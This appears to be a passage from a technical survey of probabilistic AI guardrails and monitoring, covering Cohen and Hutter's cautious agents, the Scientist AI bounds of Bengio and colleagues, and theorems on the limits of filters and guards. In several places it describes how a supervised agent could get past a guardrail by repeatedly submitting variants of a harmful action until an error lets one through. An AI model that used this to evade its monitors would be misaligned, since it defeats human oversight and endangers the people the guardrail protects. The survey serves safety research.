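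Nobody has to define E or think of it in advance, as long as a computer could recognize it within certain time and memory limits. The agent is just as cautious about harmless novelties, but if the mentor does something new and the reward doesn't vanish, the agent learns that the pessimistic theory was wrong. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help tends to zero. They do not show how long either takes, and the idealized agent is practical only with very simple sets of theories.

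Cohen and colleagues' agent, which imitates a person instead of seeking reward, uses the plausible set in a similar way. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible theory of the person assigns to it. When the theories disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks the person to choose. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues later showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025) why averaging over the theories may not be enough. Keeping an advanced agent close to such an average, a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do, does not reliably control its behaviour, and they propose a more pessimistic rule.

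Cohen and colleagues also measured how quickly the caution fades in a toy problem. An assistant learns to choose restaurants for three demanding clients, who leave if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. The assistant considered 531,441 theories about the human expert's choices, with α set to 10^(−14). Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the expert about 487 times per run on average, or 1.5% of the steps, and no client left. The theorem on how often the assistant asks gives a much weaker guarantee. If all the theories had equal priors, it would limit the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking only to about 2 × 10^50, and that sum cannot exceed 32,768 over a run of this length anyway.

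## Does the harm bound survive an approximate posterior?

The bound from the most pessimistic plausible theory assumes an exact posterior. It survives an approximate one if the network never severely underweights the true theory and the operator admits more theories to the plausible set to compensate. None of the certificates described so far can establish this for a deployed network. Bengio and colleagues (2025) leave the effect of approximation error as an open problem. The plausible set is harder to approximate than the posterior because it depends on small weights. A theory with a posterior of 0.0001 barely affects an average over theories, but it determines the bound if it is the most pessimistic theory in the plausible set.

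### How much underweighting the bound can absorb

With an exact posterior, the true theory stays in the plausible set with probability at least 1 − δ if the set's cut-off α is below the critical mass, defined as δ times that theory's prior.

A short extension of the argument covers a network. Let p be the exact posterior of the true theory and q the weight the network gives it. Suppose that q is never less than p divided by e^ε, whatever the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ:

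q ≥ p / e^ε ≥ (critical mass) / e^ε

The set includes every theory with a weight of at least α, so the operator can keep the true theory in it by dividing α by e^ε. Overweighting the true theory does no damage, and neither do errors on the other theories. If the network breaks the condition with probability β, the probability that the set omits the true theory is at most δ + β.

Here are the four theories from the previous section again, each with a prior of 0.25, and a network that gives theory C a quarter of its correct weight:

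| Theory | Probability of harm | Exact posterior | Network's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

At α = 0.012, the exact set contains A, B and C, so the harm bound is 0.30. The network's set contains only A and B, which lowers the bound to 0.02, although the KL divergence from the exact posterior to the network's is just 0.026 nats. Dividing α by 4 restores C to the network's set but also adds D, which raises the bound to 0.90.

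The network in the Gaussian example does worse. The previous section treated each value of θ on a fine grid as a theory and set α to about 0.0000085, so that a true value of 2.51 would stay in the set with 95% probability. With the exact posterior, the set excludes 2.51 in 0.5% of cases. With a network that halves the variance at every x, the set excludes it in 12% of cases, and in those cases the guardrail gives a harm bound of 0 even though harm is certain. At the observation where the exact posterior weight on 2.51 equals the critical mass, the network's weight is about 470 times too low, so the rule above would require dividing α by 470.

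An operator who does not know the right factor might choose a large one, but the guardrail would then block more queries. If the posterior in the grid example were exact, dividing α by 10 as a precaution would raise the share of blocked queries from 52% to 74%.

### Errors inside each theory

If the network also estimates how likely harm is under each theory, keeping the true theory in the set no longer guarantees the bound. If its estimate for the true theory is too low by at most η, the operator can restore the bound by adding η to the highest estimate in the set. Nobody knows which theory is true, so η has to cover the error for every theory in the set. For rare harms, a ratio works better. If every estimate is at least a third of the correct value, multiplying the highest one by three restores the bound.

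The operator also has to find the theory with the highest estimate. Sampling theories from the network is a slow way to do this, because the operator would need about 60,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing a theory with a weight of 0.00005 at least once. Bengio and colleagues suggest amortizing this search too, by sampling theories at a low or gradually falling temperature, a standard optimization method that concentrates samples on the best candidates. But if the search misses the most pessimistic theory, the reported maximum will be too low, and the operator can't detect the error from the output.

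### Small weights escape ordinary certificates

Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.001 and the operator accepts a 5% chance of failure. The critical mass is then 0.00005. If the exact posterior of the true theory has fallen to that value and the network cuts it by a further factor of e^10, about 22,000, the set will almost certainly lose it. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the network's barely registers the change:

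0.00005 × 10 − 0.00005 ≈ 0.00045 nats

The first term comes from the true theory, and the second from the slightly larger weights of all the others. In the opposite order, the divergence is only 0.00005 nats. To guarantee that the network underweights the true theory by at most a factor of 2, an operator would need to know that the first divergence is below about 0.00001 nats.

The order-2 Rényi divergence D₂, which an earlier section bounded with the CUBO, is much more sensitive to this error. It would be 0.74 nats here, and a valid bound of 0.006, like the one for the best regression fit in that section, would limit the underweighting to a factor of about 120. But the operator has to estimate the bound from the network's own samples. The network now gives the true theory a weight of about 2 in a billion, so a sample of practical size will not contain it, and the estimate will look excellent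 despite the error.

Few cases in a calibration test would involve the fault. The true theory here generates one simulated case in 1,000, and its posterior probability falls as low as the critical mass in at most 5% of those, so at most one simulated case in 20,000 is relevant.

A larger posterior on the true theory leaves more room for error. If that posterior is one half, the network could underestimate it by a factor of nearly 10,000 and still put it above 0.00005. Data that raise the true theory's posterior therefore also protect it from the network's errors, but they can't favor it over a rival that predicts the same data.

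An operator who can evaluate the prior and the likelihood of any named theory can bound its posterior directly instead of trusting the network's weights. Prior times likelihood, divided by a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, gives an upper bound on the theory's posterior. If this upper bound is below α, the operator can safely drop the theory. Summing prior times likelihood over all the theories found so far gives an easy lower bound on the marginal likelihood.

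This protects every theory someone examines, but not those the network never proposes. Ruling out a missing theory with a weight of 0.00005 would require an upper bound on the log marginal likelihood within 0.00005 nats of the lower bound. As with a missed peak, the upper bound is the harder one to obtain.

### Epistemic caution

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, expects its "Scientist AI" to provide guardrails for AI agents. The formal case for it is the 2026 proposal for a disinterested predictor Q that approximates the exact posterior P_n. Bengio and colleagues use a property they call epistemic caution in their accuracy argument.

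A query is a failure at level ρ if the probability is above ρ under P_n but below ρ/2 under Q, or below 1 − ρ under P_n but above 1 − ρ/2 under Q. A training process is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of deployment queries that are failures tends to zero as training computation grows. In the Gaussian example, the network's answer of 0.00135 is a failure at ρ = 0.01, since the exact value is 0.017. It is not a failure at ρ = 0.02, because the exact value is not above 0.02, or at ρ = 0.002, because the network's answer is not below 0.001.

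Epistemic caution would be almost enough to keep the true theory in the plausible set. Suppose ρ is just below the critical mass of 0.00005, and we ask Q for the probability that the true theory holds. If that query is not a failure, Q gives at least half of ρ, so lowering α to just under 0.000025 would keep the true theory in the set. But epistemic caution only limits the share of queries that fail. The weight of the true theory is a single query for each dataset, and that query may fail however small the share is.

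The property also rests on an assumption, not a result about training. Bengio and colleagues assume that, for some tolerance that shrinks to zero, the share of deployment queries on which Q and P_n differ by more than the tolerance also shrinks to zero. The property follows because every failure at level ρ involves a difference of more than ρ/2, so once the tolerance is below ρ/2, all failures are among the queries whose share shrinks to zero.

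The distribution of queries matters as much as the rate. Suppose 1% of ordinary queries concern harmful actions and the guardrail wrongly passes one in 1,000 of those. Failures then make up one query in 100,000. An agent that keeps submitting variants of a harmful action, each with the same chance of passing, will succeed after 1,000 attempts on average. The exact-posterior bound would still hold under such a search. The convergence assumption uses one query distribution for the whole of training, but an agent that adapts to the current network changes the distribution each time the network changes.

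### Margins around the threshold

Bengio and colleagues argue that if Q is within a distance d of P_n with probability above 1 − β, an operator can use Q in place of P_n by lowering the harm threshold by d. For example, to show that the exact probability of harm is below 1%, the operator would require Q to be below 1% − d.

A fixed margin in probability works poorly for rare harms. In the Gaussian example, the network's error is 1.56 percentage points, so a margin that covered it would exceed the 1% threshold and block every action. A margin in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), is more practical. The same error is 2.55 on that scale, and a margin of 2.6 lowers the threshold from 1% to 0.075%. The guardrail would then correctly block the action, because the network's estimate of 0.135% is above the new threshold, and it could still allow actions with estimates below 0.075%.

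The probability β also refers to all queries, not just those the guardrail allows, so the rate of large errors among allowed queries can exceed β. If β is 0.1% and the guardrail allows half of all queries, up to 0.2% of the allowed ones could have errors larger than the margin. If it allows only 1% of queries, because most proposed actions are dangerous, up to 10% of the allowed ones could.

Nobody yet has a way to compute d. Bengio and colleagues leave the measurement of this computational uncertainty to future work. They note that their accuracy guarantees are asymptotic, and recommend conservative margins, and abstention when uncertainty is large. They also offer two partial remedies:

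- **Asking about the posterior itself.** "The exact posterior probability of harm is below 1%" is a mathematical statement with a definite truth value, even when nobody can afford to compute it. An operator can ask Q how probable that statement is. If Q estimates the harm at 0.1% but gives the statement a probability of only 60%, the operator has good reason to abstain. But both answers come from the same network, which can be confidently wrong twice.
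- **Averaging over explanations.** A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for the answer, and Q averages its prediction over their possible truth values. This takes more computation and should reduce the error. If the Explainer never proposes the explanation that implies harm, the average will omit it, much as reweighted samples omit a missed peak.

### What the 2026 guardrail compares

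The guardrail in the 2026 proposal estimates the probability of a harmful event H twice, once assuming the system releases an answer and once assuming it doesn't. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by a set amount or more. Doubling the probability from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about as much as doubling it from one in a million to two in a million, since both raise the log-odds by 0.69.

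Comparing two estimates helps when the network underestimates both risks by the same factor, because the errors nearly cancel. An error that affects only the released answer does not cancel, and the network's mistake in the Gaussian example would reduce the estimated increase by 2.55. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues say that settings where withholding carries its own risk need a separate analysis.

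Both estimates are averages over theories. Even if Q equalled P_n, the guardrail would therefore lack the worst-theory bound.

Many individually acceptable releases can also add up to an unacceptable risk. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds of H by 0.05 and the effects accumulate, a risk of 0.1% becomes 13%. Bengio and colleagues state that the limit on a single answer does not guarantee a limit for the whole deployment, even if the guardrail uses the exact posterior. They suggest dividing an overall budget among the releases, which requires the network to be more accurate. A total budget of 0.1 in log-odds over 100 answers allows 0.001 each, so the network would have to estimate changes in the odds of harm to within about 0.1%.

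### The theorem about dangerous predictors

The main safety theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a network that steers events towards harm. Bengio and colleagues call a network dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. This definition uses probabilities from the exact posterior P_n.

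They group networks into bands with similar training loss and define two quantities. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band when the weights are random, before any training. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. The theorem is:

probability that training yields a dangerous network ≤ C × R

Within each band, the share of dangerous networks is at most R before training, and training multiplies it by at most C, so the share after training is at most C × R. Averaging over the bands preserves this bound, which completes the proof. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous network after training would be at most one in a million.

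The theorem is only as strong as the argument that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training never rewards a network for the consequences of its answers. Any increase in the share of dangerous networks would have to come from accidental correlations between danger and things training can detect, such as gradients. They expect R to be small because serious harm should require many errors that all serve the same plan. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each. If 1% of networks made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

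They stress that the theorem does not assume independence and that the 1% is only illustrative. This matters because a trained network's errors often share a cause. If one network in 1,000 has a blind spot for gradual manipulation, that blind spot alone could produce all 10,000 errors, so the share would be one in 1,000.

An appendix makes the argument geometric. It treats a network's errors as a direction in a space with d dimensions, m of which are relevant to the harm. If all directions are equally likely, an average share m/d of the squared error falls in the relevant dimensions. The probability that a larger share v does is at most:

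exp(−(d/2) × [v log(v/(m/d)) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − m/d))])

With a million dimensions, 10,000 of them relevant, the probability that the relevant share reaches 2%, twice its average, is at most about 10^(−850). With 100 dimensions, one of them relevant, the same formula gives a bound of 0.82. The conclusion therefore depends on how many independent ways the errors actually vary. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that harmful errors may not be rare if they lie along directions in which the loss hardly changes.

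They also say that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. They propose training many networks and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it. Random weights almost never give a low loss, so it would be hard even to sample the networks that define R in the important bands.

### Honest mistakes and agents that look for them

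The 2026 paper does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. LawZero's announcement of the work, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls it a formal case that rests on assumptions. The announcement likewise excludes one-off honest mistakes, as well as deliberate misuse and larger agentic systems built on the predictor.

The inference gap is a mistake of this kind. When a network returns 0.00135 instead of 0.017, the error involves no planning or coordination. The theorem's inequality still applies, because a dangerous network is defined by the resulting risk, whatever its cause. But if one wrong answer is enough to cause the harm, dangerous networks are no longer rare. If one in 100 networks in some band makes that mistake, R is at least 0.01 and the theorem offers little reassurance.

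Although the network does not coordinate its errors, an agent supervised by the guardrail can do so by searching for them. If the chatbot in the earlier example can submit many variants of each message, and the guardrail wrongly accepts 1% of them, the chatbot needs about 100 attempts per turn, or about a million queries for all 10,000 turns. That search is large but feasible, whereas the probability of passing every turn without retries is 10^(−20,000). Limiting the number of attempts, or treating repeated rejections as evidence against the agent, would make the search harder. The paper leaves adversarial queries to future work.

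An operator can still use a simpler result in the paper's first appendix, which does not involve C or R. If Q converges to P_n, and a guardrail based on P_n is safe over the whole deployment, the real system becomes equally safe in the limit. But for a network after finite training, the size of the error is again unknown.

### What efficient filters cannot distinguish

Some critics doubt that any network could estimate harm well enough, however long it is trained. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove limits on filters that screen an AI model's prompts or outputs from outside the model. Their results rest on cryptographic assumptions, chiefly that there are time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long, fixed amount of computation to solve.

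The theorem about prompts covers filters that run much faster than the model and have no access to its internals during deployment. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of prompts harmful to it such that no such filter can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. Two further versions cover stronger filters, but they assume that the malicious user shares a secret with the model or uses the model's public key.

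The theorem about outputs is closer to the guardrail's setting. For every model, there is another model of similar speed, and a standard of harm, for which no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's harmless ones. This holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. The filter may have been trained on examples of harm, but it has no access to the standard itself.

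An inference gap can persist because no efficient computation removes it. Suppose one output in 1,000 is harmful, and no efficient filter can tell which. Such a filter can do essentially no better than assign every output a 0.001 probability of harm. Those probabilities are perfectly calibrated, although unlimited computation would give 0 or 1 for each output. A guardrail that blocks outputs only when their probability of harm exceeds 1% would therefore pass all of them, including the harmful ones.

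Ball and colleagues raise two objections to the Scientist AI. Even a guardrail more powerful than the system it checks may miss dangerous outputs. They also ask why anyone would still use the untrusted agent if the guardrail has to be as capable as the agent.

The best reply to the first objection is that the theorems show only that such models and standards of harm exist. Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their prompt theorem may behave in contrived ways, but note that weaknesses once thought artificial have led to real attacks, such as a theft of more than $60 million in Ethereum in 2016. The theorems also concern telling harmful cases from harmless ones, and a guardrail can remain safe without doing this if it rejects whatever it cannot assess, though it then loses useful outputs. Lowering the threshold below 0.001 would have this effect in the example above.

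As for the second objection, an operator might want a separate checker because it has no goals, even if it doesn't save computation. The first prompt theorem also doesn't apply to a guardrail with as much computation as the agent, since it covers only much faster filters. But the operator would then have to pay for two capable systems, so the expense remains a serious objection.

### What no guard can decide

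A second kind of limit remains even with unlimited computing time. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) studies guards that must block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. It proves that, for a model that can produce every finite string, such a guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always gives the right verdict in finite time. If the policy is undecidable, every guard misjudges infinitely many strings, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

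Many natural policies are undecidable in their most general form. For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever perform a harmful action, for the same reason that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop. This affects the harm bound's estimates within each theory, because even a theory that describes the world completely may provide no general way to compute whether a proposed program does harm.

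The theorem does not rule out a perfect guard when outputs have a maximum length. Such a guard exists in principle, though it may be impractical to find or run. The theorem also sets no minimum average error. Amer and colleagues show that for any distribution of outputs and any tolerance, some guard blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks a permitted one with a probability below the tolerance. The work on cryptographic limits addresses the separate question of whether an efficient guard exists.

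A probabilistic guardrail does not need perfect verdicts, because an upper bound on the probability of harm can be valid even when it is too high. Undecidability therefore does not rule out a one-sided guarantee, but the guardrail will be over-cautious. Amer and colleagues warn that over-caution can itself reduce safety, because a blocked output may contain a warning or a remedy. Their point also applies to the 2026 guardrail's assumption that withholding an answer is the safe choice.

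A low average error gives little protection against an adversary. If 1% of uses are adversarial and 10% of those get a forbidden output past the guard, the expected loss per use is at least a thousandth of the loss from one success. Amer and colleagues derive this lower bound for any guard, whatever its average error.

Their most practical response to their own theorem is to check each action as the program runs. A monitor that can observe and stop every action can perfectly enforce a list of forbidden actions, because it only has to recognize the next action, not predict the whole run. This works for an action such as deleting a specified file. But if the harm comes later, from a sequence of individually ordinary actions, the monitor again needs an estimate of what will follow.
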